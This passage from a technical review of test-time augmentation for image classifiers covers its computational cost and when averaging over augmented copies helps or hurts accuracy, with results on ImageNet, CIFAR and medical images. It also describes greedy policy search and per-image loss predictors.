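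The size of the mismatch also depends on the software. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026) compares two common implementations of the random training crop. Crop sizes are more skewed in the TensorFlow version than in the PyTorch version, and the TensorFlow version almost never gave a small vision transformer better accuracy. If the TensorFlow version picks small regions more often, networks trained with it see larger objects, and the factor of 0.8 would not hold for them.

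#### The case of InceptionV3

InceptionV3 is designed for images of 299 by 299 pixels, but Shanmugam and colleagues resized all images to 256. Their other three networks are designed for 224 pixels and came within about half a point of their usual accuracy. The wrong input size is therefore a likely reason for InceptionV3's poor baseline. Pixel scaling may be another, since Inception networks often need pixel values scaled differently.

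Enlarging objects is a more doubtful explanation for the gain of 2.79 points. If it were the cause, the most enlarged of the 30 copies should have been the most useful. But when the researchers later learned a weight for each copy, the 10% enlargements got a weight of zero on all four networks, and InceptionV3's accuracy still rose slightly.

InceptionV3 also gains a lot at its proper resolution, with 12 crops adding 1.7 points and 144 adding 2.4, based on the figures in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. These gains suggest that the mismatch accounts for about 0.4 to 1.1 of the 2.79 points, though this is only a rough estimate because the policies differ. The 30 passes through the network recovered less than half of a shortfall that the usual preprocessing avoids in one pass.

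### What the extra passes cost

One forward pass through ResNet-50 takes about 4.1 billion arithmetic operations, according to *StableTTA*, so classifying ten augmented copies of an image takes about 41 billion and thirty copies about 123 billion. Preparing the copies takes almost no time by comparison. *Adaptive Test-Time Augmentation for Low-Power CPU* (2021) reports 0.8 milliseconds for a crop and 0.9 for a flip, even on a small mobile processor.

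If the graphics processor would otherwise be partly idle, running ten copies as one batch takes less than ten times as long as running one. Batching doesn't reduce the number of operations, however, and it saves no time on a busy server that already fills its batches with different images.

A larger network usually adds more accuracy than extra crops do for the same computation. *StableTTA* lists two published ten-crop results for ResNet-50, 76.9% and 77.2%, and ten crops take about 41 billion operations. A single pass through ResNet-101, a deeper version of the same design, gives 77.4% with 7.8 billion operations, and one through ResNet-152 gives 78.3% with 11.5 billion. EfficientNet-B0 reached 78.88% with ten random crops, while the larger B1 reached 78.80% with one crop and roughly a fifth of the computation. In 2014, seven separately trained GoogLeNets with one crop each came within 0.2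 points of one GoogLeNet with 144 crops, using a twentieth of the computation.

"Dense" evaluation takes less computation than classifying many separate crops, because the network slides over the whole image and shares computation between overlapping regions. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced VGG, compared the two methods and reported a top-1 error of 24.6% with crops, 24.8% with dense evaluation and 24.4% with both combined.

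*StableTTA* proposes a method that needs even less computation. It crops the grid of features that the network computes just before its final layer, then averages the logits from three versions of that grid. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 77.46%, a gain as large as that from ten crops, although the network runs on the image only once and does practically no extra computation. In ResNet-50 the remaining steps are a plain average over the grid and one linear layer, so averaging the three sets of logits is algebraically the same as making one prediction that gives the middle of the picture more weight than the edges. On ConvNeXt, a newer family of convolutional networks, the method added at most 0.15 points.

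Test-time augmentation makes more sense when a larger network isn't an option, for instance when the device has little storage or the user can't train or replace the model. In the 2021 study of low-power processors, ten crops raised the accuracy of two MobileNets, compact networks designed for phones, by 3.1 and 2.9 points. The study's adaptive variant kept the same gains and ran faster than processing all the copies in sequence. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest that a small network with several copies can beat a larger one without them, and cite MobileNetV2 against ResNet-50 on the flower photographs. That result depends on learned weights, since with plain averaging MobileNetV2 reached 90.47%, below ResNet-50's 91.72%.

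Predicting on extra copies of each test image can also reduce the training needed to reach a given accuracy. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) tries to reach 94% accuracy as fast as possible, and predicts on six versions of each test image: the original, two versions shifted by one pixel, and the mirror images of all three. It gives the original and its mirror image double weight. More crops would have raised accuracy further, but they would have added more prediction time than they could save in training.

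### Vision transformers and current practice

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and lets the network combine information from any of them at every layer. Published measurements of test-time augmentation on these networks are scarce. *StableTTA* tested ViT-B/16, a standard transformer of 87 million parameters, alongside a ResNet-50 trained with a more recent recipe. These are the top-1 accuracies after averaging the probabilities over 32 random copies:

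| | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50, newer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 81.07 | 80.86 |
| Flips | 81.02 | 81.01 |
| Crops | 81.43 | 81.12 |
| Flips and crops | 81.45 | 81.19 |

The best policy added 0.38 points to the transformer and 0.33 to the ResNet, for 32 times the computation. Flips alone did nothing for the transformer. (The same paper advertises accuracies above 95%, but those come from blending each image with others in batches sorted by class, which ordinary test data would not allow.)

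*StableTTA* attributes the small gain to networks barely reacting to flips and crops they were trained with, which agrees with the earlier variance argument. The transformer design is probably not the main reason, since the ResNet gained just as little. The newer ResNet recipe also trains on smaller crops than it tests on, for the reason Touvron and colleagues gave, which leaves less of a mismatch for the copies to correct. The crops in this experiment only shift the image, whereas the random copies that added 1.42 points in 2020 also rescaled it.

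Single-crop evaluation now appears to be the norm. In 2019, Touvron and colleagues compared the best ImageNet networks on single crops, including one pretrained on 940 million images that reached 86.4%. The 2026 baselines in *StableTTA* also use a single pass for all 71 network versions, and the 2024 CIFAR-10 paper calls multi-crop prediction a "classic method" for ImageNet. Estimating a gain of a few tenths of a point for the largest pretrained image models, with ten or more times the parameters of ViT-B/16, would be a guess based on much smaller networks.

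## When averaging makes predictions worse

Even when averaging raises accuracy overall, it makes some correct predictions wrong. When Shanmugam and colleagues averaged ResNet-18's predictions on ImageNet over 30 crops, flips and enlargements, accuracy rose by 1.65 percentage points, but a little over a third of the changed labels were wrong. If exactly a third of the changes went from right to wrong and the rest from wrong to right, averaging would have corrected the predictions for 3.3% of all images and made 1.65%, or about one in sixty, wrong.

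In *Skin Lesion Classification Through Test Time Augmentation and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Cino, Distante and colleagues (2025) give full counts for photographs of skin lesions. They tested six networks on about 2,500 images in eight classes, averaging predictions over the original image, two mirror images and three rotations (90, 180 and 270 degrees).

| | Labels changed | Turned right | Turned wrong | Net |
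|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 82 | 52 | 22 | +30 |
| ResNet-152 | 93 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 105 | 55 | 39 | +16 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 106 | 65 | 31 | +34 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 102 | 59 | 32 | +27 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 113 | 67 | 40 | +27 |

Averaging changed 601 predicted labels. It corrected 338, made 204 wrong, and replaced one wrong class with another in the remaining 59. The 204 new errors are 34% of the changes, which is close to the ImageNet figure. ResNet-152 gained 40 correct labels and lost 40, so its accuracy stayed the same although 93 images got a different label.

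The paper reports accuracy gains of at most 0.33 points, which understates the improvement. It averages eight yes-or-no accuracies, one per class, and a misclassified image counts as an error in only two of them. The share of correctly classified images rises by at most about 1.3 points.

### Crops and enlargements that favour the wrong class

Shanmugam and colleagues found that many of the ImageNet pictures whose predicted labels changed contain objects from more than one class, such as a palace with a dome, a plate of guacamole, or a pianist on stage with a trombone. A corner crop cuts away part of the palace, so the dome fills more of the image and the average shifts towards "dome". ImageNet allows one label per picture, so this shift counts as a mistake if the annotator chose "palace" and as a correction if they chose "dome". Some of the errors that averaging introduces therefore reflect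 the labelling rule more than a failure to recognise objects.

Other changes involve classes that look alike. Enlarging an image of an Egyptian cat changes the prediction to "tabby", apparently because the enlargement emphasises the fur. Enlarging an image of a leatherback turtle changes the prediction to "terrapin", which the researchers attribute to enlargement obscuring the difference in size between the two animals. This explanation is less convincing than the others, because photographers stand at different distances, and this changes an animal's apparent size by far more than the largest enlargement, which is 10%.

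On Flowers-102, averaging over the same set of crops helped some classes and hurt others. Roses gained most. The networks often confused them with flowers of a similar colour or shape, and most crops of a rose still show the petal texture that sets it apart. Bougainvillea lost most, because its distinguishing feature is a small white centre that a crop can easily miss. Other crops show mainly background, which may be why averaging mislabelled one bougainvillea as a mallow. ResNet-50 was equally accurate on primulas and sword lilies, but averaging helped only the primulas, whose texture, size and colour vary less from picture to picture.

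These explanations come from looking at selected pictures. No experiment tested, for example, whether the crops that miss the white centre are the ones the model assigns to a class other than bougainvillea. The explanations fit the earlier finding that the 10% enlargements received a weight of zero on ImageNet. A single policy applies to every class, so a user who drops the crops to avoid errors on bougainvillea also loses the gain on roses.

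### Transformations that change the label

Averaging can hurt even a perfect classifier when a transformation changes the correct label. Rotating a digit by ten degrees doesn't cause this problem, but turning an idealised 6 upside down makes it an exact 9. Given the original 6 and the rotated copy, a perfect classifier correctly reads one as 6 and the other as 9, so averaging its predictions gives each digit a probability of 0.5. Starting with a 9 gives the same result, so the average can't distinguish the two digits. Neither a better network nor more copies in the same two orientations would fix this.

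Mirroring an image can change its correct label. It turns a "b" into a "d" and swaps left and right in any label that names a side of the body. The dental study *Automated Detection and Ordinal Severity Grading of Periapical Lesions on Panoramic Radiographs* justifies mirroring on the grounds that the two sides of a panoramic view are broadly symmetric. That is reasonable for grading lesion severity, but it would fail if the label were a location such as "lower left".

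Changing an image's colours can remove evidence that a classifier uses without changing the correct label. Cino and colleagues found that turning some training images grey made their networks worse, probably because colour is one of the main differences between a melanoma and a harmless mole. This result is about training, but it is also a good reason to leave out grey copies at test time.

### Copies unlike the training images

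Copies can also mislead a network because it has never seen images like them. Shanmugam and colleagues tried a second, broader policy of 128 copies, which added changes such as contrast, brightness and shearing. They had trained their networks only with flips and crops. On CIFAR-100, plain averaging over the 30 ordinary copies had raised accuracy by 1.33 points, but averaging over the 128 copies lowered it by 0.96 points, from 74.37% to 73.41%.

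The broader policy still helped on ImageNet, but the four networks kept only about 30% to 50% of their earlier gains. On STL-10, the broader policy gave a larger gain than the narrower one (0.98 points against 0.66). Unfamiliar transformations are therefore risky but not always harmful.

How the predictions are combined matters more when some augmented copies are unusual. Taking the highest logit for each class instead of the average lowered the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy by more than ten points. With the maximum, one unusual copy can decide the label if it produces a high logit for a wrong class, while averaging over 128 copies reduces that copy's influence.

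### Large losses on small medical images

The largest published losses come from *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, in which Daniel Nobrega Medeiros tested three collections from MedMNIST, a set of medical images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The collections show colorectal tissue (nine classes), skin lesions (seven) and blood cells (eight). Medeiros trained four models from scratch on each collection: logistic regression (a single layer of weights on the raw pixels), a small fully connected network, a three-layer convolutional network, and ResNet-18.

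At test time, each copy received a random mix of flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. The tests used 1 to 100 copies, excluding the original image. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the original, then for the average over 50 copies, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| | Tissue | Skin | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.3 → 46.0 (−5.3) | 67.3 → 66.9 (−0.5) | 74.7 → 67.1 (−7.7) |
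| Fully connected | 50.4 → 49.9 (−0.6) | 68.4 → 68.4 (−0.1) | 79.5 → 70.7 (−8.8) |
| Small convolutional | 88.1 → 59.6 (−28.6) | 75.7 → 73.2 (−2.4) | 94.5 → 79.8 (−14.8) |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0 → 55.4 (−31.6) | 74.2 → 75.8 (+1.6) | 95.7 → 85.7 (−10.0) |

Accuracy fell in 11 of 12 cases, but the size of the loss varied widely. The skin test set has 2,005 images, so the fully connected network lost only about two correct answers there, and logistic regression about ten. About two thirds of the skin images show ordinary moles, so a model that always answered "mole" would score about 67%. The two simplest models barely beat that, so they had little accuracy to lose. The losses on tissue and blood cells are far too large to dismiss as a difference of a few images.

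#### More copies

In the paper's results, the convolutional models' performance drops sharply when one altered copy replaces the original, then slowly and partly recovers as more copies are added. ResNet-18 lost 43 points on tissue with one copy and 31.6 with 50. On blood cells it lost 21.1 points with one copy, 9.2 with 10 and 10.0 with 50. The body of the paper describes this pattern correctly, but the abstract says that the harm grows with the number of copies, and the introduction calls the decline monotonic.

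That pattern fits the earlier variance argument. Averaging fifty copies worked better than using one, but most of the loss came from errors that all the copies shared. Medeiros draws the same conclusion and attributes the damage to a systematic shift in the inputs.

#### What the ablations changed

Medeiros tested colour and blur changes separately from geometric ones. The paper gives exact figures for ResNet-18 on blood cells with 25 copies: accuracy fell from 95.7% on the original images to 90.1% with colour and blur changes alone, 88.1% with flips, rotations and crops, and 85.4% with everything combined. The paper advises preferring colour and blur changes on small images, but even these lowered accuracy by more than five points here.

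Switching from the mean to majority voting or to a confidence-weighted average made little difference.

Adding the original image to the average helped a lot when there were few altered copies. With one copy, it cut the small convolutional network's loss on tissue from 37.0 points to 8.6, and ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 21.1 to 2.6. With ten copies, it cut ResNet-18's loss only from 9.2 to 7.2. The benefit shrank because the original's weight in a plain average falls from one half with one copy to one eleventh with ten.

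### Does batch normalisation explain the losses?

Medeiros mainly blames the batch normalisation layers in the two convolutional models, which use means and variances stored from unaltered training images. Suppose, for example, that a layer's activations had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and that blurring halves both. The layer subtracts the stored mean and divides by the stored deviation, so its output has a mean of −1 and a deviation of 0.5, instead of the 0 and 1 that later layers received in training. Every blurred copy shifts the output in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel the shift.

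An experiment by Medeiros supports this account. Medeiros re-estimated the stored statistics from the altered test images, which is strictly speaking test-time adaptation. With the original image and ten altered copies, this cut ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 7.2 points to 1.3.

Other results show that batch normalisation can't fully explain the losses. Logistic regression and the fully connected network don't use it, yet they lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells, close to ResNet-18's 10.0. On tissue, where the convolutional models lost most, re-estimating the normalisation statistics made accuracy worse. Medeiros suggests that the altered tissue images were too different from the training images to give usable statistics.

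A simpler explanation for all four models is that none of them had trained on altered images. Logistic regression has a separate set of weights for each pixel, so mirroring an image matches every pixel with weights learned for the opposite side. Convolutional networks cope better with shifted content, but nothing in their training taught them to ignore blur or a change of contrast. Batch normalisation may well also make their predictions worse. Medeiros did not train the same convolutional networks with augmentation or without batch normalisation, so the results cannot separate the two causes.

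Rotating, cropping and blurring probably harm predictions on tissue images more than flips do, because a microscope slide has no natural way up. Rotating an image or enlarging a crop means calculating new pixel values from neighbouring ones, which smooths fine texture, and blurring smooths it directly. In an image 28 pixels wide, texture may be all that distinguishes two kinds of tissue. This explanation is a guess, because Medeiros tested flips only together with rotations and crops.

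#### The exception and the calibration results

Test-time augmentation improved accuracy in only one case, ResNet-18 on skin lesions, where it also reduced expected calibration error from 0.196 to 0.039. For the small convolutional network on blood cells, it lowered accuracy by 14.8 points and raised calibration error from 0.011 to 0.136.

Medeiros infers that averaging may help when a model is poorly calibrated and the transformations suit the images, and notes that skin lesions have no natural orientation. Tissue and blood cells have no natural orientation either, so the suitability of the transformations doesn't explain the difference. The evidence that poor calibration matters comes from a single case. Temperature scaling can also improve a poorly calibrated network's probabilities, without requiring extra copies of each image.

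#### How far the results carry

The paper states several of the study's limits. The images are tiny, the models were trained from scratch, and Medeiros did not try learned policies. The table also gives no error bars or repeat runs, although a different random start could hardly explain a loss of 30 points.

Medeiros's reason for expecting larger images to be safer, that the same transformation changes them proportionally less, only partly holds for rotation. A 15-degree turn moves a point at the middle of an edge by about 13% of the image's width, whether the image is 28 pixels wide or 224. The smoothing does shrink with resolution, because it affects detail about a pixel across. A larger image can lose that detail and still show the shape of a cell.

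### Other medical results from 2025 and 2026

No other recent medical study listed here found losses as large as those in the tissue results, and most found small gains. The closest comparison, which also uses blood cells, is *Test-Time Augmentation for Cross-Domain Leukocyte Classification via OOD Filtering and Self-Ensembling* (Putzu, Loddo and Di Ruberto, 2025). The researchers trained seven kinds of network on one laboratory's images of white blood cells and tested them on another's. One of their four collections, PBC, is the source of MedMNIST's blood-cell images, but its images are about 360 pixels across instead of 28. The networks started from ImageNet weights and trained with the same 14 transformations used at test time.

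On Raabin, an image collection from several laboratories in Iran, averaging over the original and 14 augmented copies raised accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations of network and training set. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.7 percentage points to a gain of 5.7. The test set has only about 229 images, so the largest loss means four fewer images classified correctly.

The effect is hard to predict. On another collection, AML, an InceptionV3 trained on PBC lost 3.6 points, while one trained on a different collection, LDWBC, gained 5.7 with the same policy and test images. Putzu and colleagues respond to such losses by discarding copies whose internal features lie far from those of the training data.

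Their study differs from Medeiros's in resolution, pretraining, training transformations and the inclusion of the original image, so we can't tell which difference prevented the large losses. The skin-lesion networks of Cino and colleagues resemble theirs in all four respects. Those networks were trained with flips and with rotations through any angle, and five of the six improved. Matching the training and test transformations plausibly explains the better results in both studies, though nobody varied it alone.

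*AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models* (Aboshosha, Ul Rehman and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by testing the same trained networks on the same images with and without 16-copy averaging. The table shows F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and AUC, which measures how well the scores rank mpox above other conditions, regardless of the decision threshold. Higher is better for both.

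| | F1, off | F1, on | AUC, off | AUC, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.917 | 0.919 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.918 | 0.922 |
| Weighted ensemble | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The vision transformer ranked the images slightly better with averaging but classified them slightly worse. The researchers suggest that averaging shifted the best threshold. All these differences are small compared with the variation between test folds. The ensemble's F1, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.043 across folds.

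When a system must also locate the lesion, whether averaging helps depends on how the user weighs finding more lesions against avoiding false alarms. *Automated Detection and Ordinal Severity Grading of Periapical Lesions on Panoramic Radiographs* reports that pooling detections from three versions of each image improved average precision at every severity grade. At an unchanged confidence threshold of 0.30, however, pooling raised true detections from 745 to 812 and false alarms from 255 to 497. Pooling differs from averaging because a detection can survive even if only one version produces it.

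### Checks before adopting a policy

The easiest check is to look at the augmented copies. If a person would label one differently from the original, or could no longer label it, the transformation doesn't belong in the policy. The copies should also match the training pipeline in details such as pixel scaling and how empty borders are filled.

The next step is to measure the classifier's accuracy on each kind of copy separately, using held-out labelled images. One altered copy per image was enough to reveal the 43-point loss on tissue. A transformation that lowers accuracy somewhat may still help when its predictions are averaged with others, but a loss that large is a reason to remove it.

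Without labelled images, a user can still measure how often the model predicts the same class for a copy as for the original. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues computed this agreement for each of their 30 copies in *When and Why Test-Time Augmentation Works*, an earlier version of their paper. Agreement was lowest for InceptionV3, which gained the most from averaging, and highest for ResNet-50, which gained the least. When agreement is high, averaging can change little, but low agreement doesn't show whether averaging will make predictions better or worse.

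The decisive check compares the full policy with the ordinary prediction on the same labelled images, and counts the predictions turned right (R) and turned wrong (W) separately. If averaging had no real effect on accuracy, each of these changes would be equally likely to go either way, and R − W would have a standard deviation of about √(R + W). That gives a simple test:

z = (R − W) / √(R + W)

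A z above 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. In the skin-lesion table, z is 27/√91, or 2.8, for EfficientNet-B6. For EfficientNet-B4 it is 16/√94, or 1.7, so that gain could easily be due to chance. At B6's rates of change, a user would need about 1,300 labelled images for z to reach 2.

Smaller validation sets can give arbitrary answers about whether to average. In *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, Ocak and Çatak (2026) classified bone lesions on X-rays and used a sound procedure to decide whether to average. In each of five splits of the data, they used held-out validation images to choose between a single prediction and an average over four versions of each image, before scoring the chosen method on the test images. Averaging did better on the validation images in three splits, and the single prediction did better in two.

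Each validation set had about 428 images, of which about 39 showed malignant tumours. The researchers chose between the two methods by balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the three classes, so one malignant image could move the score by about 0.85 points. In the one set-up where they scored both methods on all the test sets, the scores differed by 0.09 to 1.07 points. One or two images may therefore have decided the choice, and the mixed result is weak evidence that averaging suits some splits better than others.

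The counts should also be broken down by class, since a net gain can include a loss in the class that matters most. With EfficientNet-B6, Cino and colleagues found that averaging raised the share of melanomas the network caught from 78% to 79%, but lowered the share of vascular lesions it caught from 96% to 92%. The test set had only about 25 vascular lesions, so that drop represents a single image. Measuring such changes reliably in rare classes requires many more labelled examples.

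If the application uses a decision threshold or a fitted temperature, the user should set it again on the averaged predictions. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of averaging with that of an outdated threshold, as may have happened with the mpox transformer.

Retraining the model is a reason to repeat all of this. Shanmugam and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 on increasing numbers of flower photographs, and the gain from averaging fell to almost nothing once the training data had grown by 60% to 70%. The later version of their paper reports the opposite correlation across datasets, with larger gains for those that had more images per class. The retraining experiment is better evidence because it changed only the amount of data, but it covers only one network and one dataset.

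## Choosing which transformations to apply

A user can pick the transformations by hand, run a program that searches for a good set using labelled images, or use a second network to choose transformations for each test image. On undamaged ImageNet photographs, with twenty or more crops, a set found by search has improved accuracy by at most a few tenths of a percentage point over the same number of random crops. Choosing transformations for each image has helped mainly on damaged images.

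### Greedy policy search

Molchanov and colleagues introduced greedy policy search in 2020. Each candidate in the search is a complete sequence of transformations for making one copy of an image, such as a 12-degree rotation, then higher contrast, then a random crop.

1. Draw about 1,000 candidates at random.
2. Apply each one to every validation image, run the network and store the predicted probabilities.
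3. Start with an empty policy.
4. Average each candidate's stored predictions with those of the current policy, and compute the calibrated log-likelihood of the result.
5. Add the candidate with the best score, then repeat step 4 until the policy has enough copies.

When the search adds copy number t, the new average is

(t − 1)/t × current average + 1/t × candidate's predictions

so all chosen copies count equally. A chosen candidate stays in the pool, and choosing it twice doubles its weight.

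Steps 4 and 5 only average stored numbers, so they need no further runs of the network. The greedy search scores only about 20,000 averages, although there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 candidates out of 1,000. It may miss the best set, because it never removes a candidate it has added.

The example below shows one step with invented numbers. It uses two classes, three validation images and one copy already in the policy. The first three columns give the probability of the true class.

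| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Correct | Log-likelihood | Calibrated log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy so far | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Candidate A alone | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 2 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Candidate B alone | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 2 | −0.63 | −0.51 |
| Policy averaged with A | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 2 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| Policy averaged with B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 2 | −0.53 | −0.42 |

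The search adds B. Candidate A is better alone, but it repeats the policy's mistake on image 3, which B partly corrects. Averaging with B also pulls the probabilities towards 0.5, which is why A scores better on plain log-likelihood. Temperature scaling undoes this pull, and at a temperature of about 0.32 the last row becomes 0.94, 0.86 and 0.35. Accuracy is the same with either candidate.

*Test-Time Augmentation Meets Variational Bayes* (2024) found something similar in a small experiment with real transformations. The transformation that performed worst alone was sometimes worth keeping in the average.

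#### Which score to search with

Molchanov and colleagues ran the search on CIFAR-100 with each of the three scores. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with 100 random crops and flips for comparison.

| | VGG | PreResNet-110 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops and flips | 81.30 | 83.21 | 85.53 |
| Search by accuracy | 81.17 | 83.01 | 85.71 |
| Search by log-likelihood | 81.89 | 83.55 | 86.22 |
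| Search by calibrated log-likelihood | 82.21 | 83.54 | 86.44 |

Searching by accuracy was no better than not searching, even though the table measures accuracy. The validation set had 5,000 images, so each image changes accuracy by 0.02 points, and the best of 1,100 candidates may have scored highest by chance. Log-likelihood is less noisy but favours weak transformations too much, because it penalises strong ones for making the network's confidence wrong, even though temperature scaling can correct this.

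#### Gains on undamaged images

On ImageNet, the learned policy improved modestly on random crops. With 20 augmented copies of each image, ResNet-50 reached 80.93% accuracy with the learned policy and 80.63% with random crops. The gains were smaller for EfficientNet-B2 (0.19 points) and EfficientNet-B5 (0.08 points, or 20 of the 25,000 test images).

With only five copies, the advantage over random crops was larger, at 0.60, 0.46 and 0.12 points. However, five random crops are a weak baseline. EfficientNet-B5 reached 84.26% accuracy with the five standard fixed crops, slightly more than the 84.20% with five learned copies.

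On CIFAR-100, the learned policy improved accuracy over random crops by at most 0.14 points with five copies of each image, but by 0.28 to 0.85 points with a hundred. On CIFAR-10, the differences in accuracy were 0.1 points or less.

A policy can be reused on another network without repeating the search. Policies that Molchanov and colleagues found for ResNet-50 and the two EfficientNets also beat random crops and ten-crop evaluation on the much larger EfficientNet-L2. Moving a policy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hurt performance more than moving it to another network, but every transferred policy still beat random crops and flips on calibrated log-likelihood.

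### Why a training policy often works badly at test time

Reusing the training policy at test time is convenient, but that policy can distort images heavily. Molchanov and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks with a version of RandAugment, which applies several random transformations up to a chosen maximum strength. At the strength they used, it could rotate an image by 60 degrees or hide a large part of it.

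Averaging over five such copies made all three CIFAR-100 networks less accurate than a single prediction on the original image. WideResNet's accuracy fell from 84.06% to 82.46%. With a hundred copies it reached 86.12%, higher than with random crops and flips. This fits the earlier variance argument if strong transformations make the errors larger but less alike. On CIFAR-10, however, two of the three networks stayed slightly below their accuracy on the original image even with a hundred copies.

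The best transformations can also be milder for testing than for training. A distorted image that the network misclassifies can be useful in training because the network learns from the correction. At test time there is no correction, and the wrong prediction is included in the average. For WideResNet, the best transformation strength was 45 for training and 35 for testing, which correspond to maximum rotations of 60 and about 47 degrees.

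Networks trained only with crops and flips tolerated much less augmentation. Greedy search still found useful transformations for them, but it chose strengths almost half as large and picked the unaltered image far more often.

### Choosing for each image

A fixed policy applies the same transformations to every image, even though a noisy photograph may need smoothing and a blurred one sharpening. Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Learning Loss for Test-Time Augmentation*, trained a small second network, the loss predictor, to choose transformations for each image.

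The predictor chooses among 12 versions of an image: the original, rotations of 20 degrees either way, two zooms, two colour changes, automatic contrast and four levels of sharpness, two of which blur the image. To train it, the researchers ran the fixed classifier on all 12 versions of each training image and recorded the losses. The predictor takes only the untransformed image as input and learns to rank the 12 losses. It doesn't need to predict their exact values, because the user only needs to know which versions are best.

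At test time, the classifier runs on the k versions of the image with the lowest predicted losses, and the user averages the results. With k = 1, the method amounts to correcting the image before making one prediction.

The table gives error rates in per cent for a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-100-C. Cost is relative to one prediction.

| | Cost | Undamaged | 15 corruptions | 4 held-out corruptions |
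|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 21.39 | 45.15 | 41.59 |
| Original and mirror image | 2.00 | 20.84 | 44.28 | 40.71 |
| Five crops | 5.00 | 21.46 | 45.27 | 41.63 |
| One version chosen at random | 1.00 | 27.30 | 47.15 | 43.49 |
| Loss predictor, k = 1 | 1.01 | 20.47 | 41.92 | 37.57 |
| Loss predictor, k = 2 | 2.01 | 20.43 | 40.84 | 36.78 |
| Loss predictor, k = 2, plus mirror images | 4.02 | 20.41 | 39.90 | 35.89 |

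The predictor lowered the error on corrupted images by 3.2 points with about 1% more computation, while five crops had no effect. This comparison favours the predictor, because it had trained on images with the same 15 corruptions. The last column gives a fairer comparison, using four corruptions held out of training. The error there fell by 4.0 points, so the benefit carried over, though two of the four, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, closely resemble kinds the predictor had seen.

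A user who knows which corruptions to expect can instead train the classifier on them. Kim and colleagues tried this on a Wide-ResNet trained with AugMix, a method that blends several randomly altered versions of each training image. Adding the 15 corruptions to training brought the average error on them to 30.1%, compared with 33.2% for the predictor with k = 1. On the held-out corruptions, the two had nearly the same error, at 30.5% and 30.8%. The predictor did better on undamaged images, where the error stayed at 23.3%, compared with 25.2% for the retrained classifier. The predictor can also be used when retraining the classifier isn't possible.

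#### ImageNet results

The case for the predictor is weaker on ImageNet. These results are for ResNet-50 with standard training, measured as top-1 error (%) on undamaged images and mean corruption error on damaged ones.

| | Cost | Undamaged | 15 corruptions | 4 held-out corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central crop | 1 | 24.14 | 78.93 | 75.42 |
| Ten crops | 10 | 23.04 | 76.69 | 72.98 |
| Greedy policy search, 4 copies | 4 | 23.44 | 77.27 | 73.87 |
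| Loss predictor, k = 1 | 1 | 24.14 | 75.52 | 74.29 |
| Loss predictor, k = 2, plus mirror images | 4 | 23.74 | 74.00 | 72.59 |

With k = 1, the predictor did not improve results on undamaged photographs, and it left about 75% of them unaltered. On the held-out corruptions, it gained 1.1 points, less than ten-crop evaluation did. This setting still requires much less computation than any other option. With four passes, the predictor beat ten-crop evaluation on both sets of corruptions.

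Kim and colleagues' predictor made sensible choices on damaged images. It tended to choose blurring or shrinking for images with Gaussian noise, and sharpening or enlarging for those with defocus blur, and it did so more often as the damage got worse. They also trained a predictor to choose among the five standard crops of undamaged ImageNet images. Classifying only the chosen crop was about as accurate as averaging the predictions for all five.

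#### The oracle bound

To measure how much a perfect predictor could gain, Kim and colleagues computed the accuracy of an oracle that always picks the version of an image with the lowest true loss. The oracle raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy from 79.3% to 90.7% on undamaged CIFAR-100 images, and ResNet-50's from 77.6% to 87.6% on ImageNet. Choosing a version at random gave 73.7% and 73.1%, respectively.

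They read this as a sign of great potential, but the oracle needs the label to compute the loss, and a real predictor doesn't have the label. Much of the gap may come from lucky guesses. If a classifier guessed at random between two classes, independently on each of the 12 versions, the oracle would be right whenever at least one guess was right, which has probability 1 − (1/2)¹², or 99.98%. Any method that chose a version without the label would be right at most 50% of the time.

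The actual predictor gained 0.9 points on undamaged CIFAR-100 images, less than a tenth of the oracle's 11.4. On ImageNet test images, its predicted losses had an average correlation of only 0.30 with the true losses. The researchers also could not train a useful predictor for classifiers trained with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another.

### Successive transformations and adjustable strengths

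An image can be both dark and noisy, but the loss predictor ranks only single transformations. Ranking every sequence of three would mean predicting 12³ = 1,728 losses. *Cyclic test time augmentation with entropy weight method* (Chun, Lee and Kim, 2022) modifies the predictor to select transformations one at a time. The transformed image goes back into the predictor, which selects again until it reaches a stopping point or a fixed number of rounds (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*). If this produces several copies, Chun and colleagues give more weight to those on which the classifier is less uncertain.

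Running the classifier repeatedly takes time. SuccessTTA, which Wang and colleagues also cover, adds a recurrent network that outputs the transformations one after another, so the classifier runs only once.

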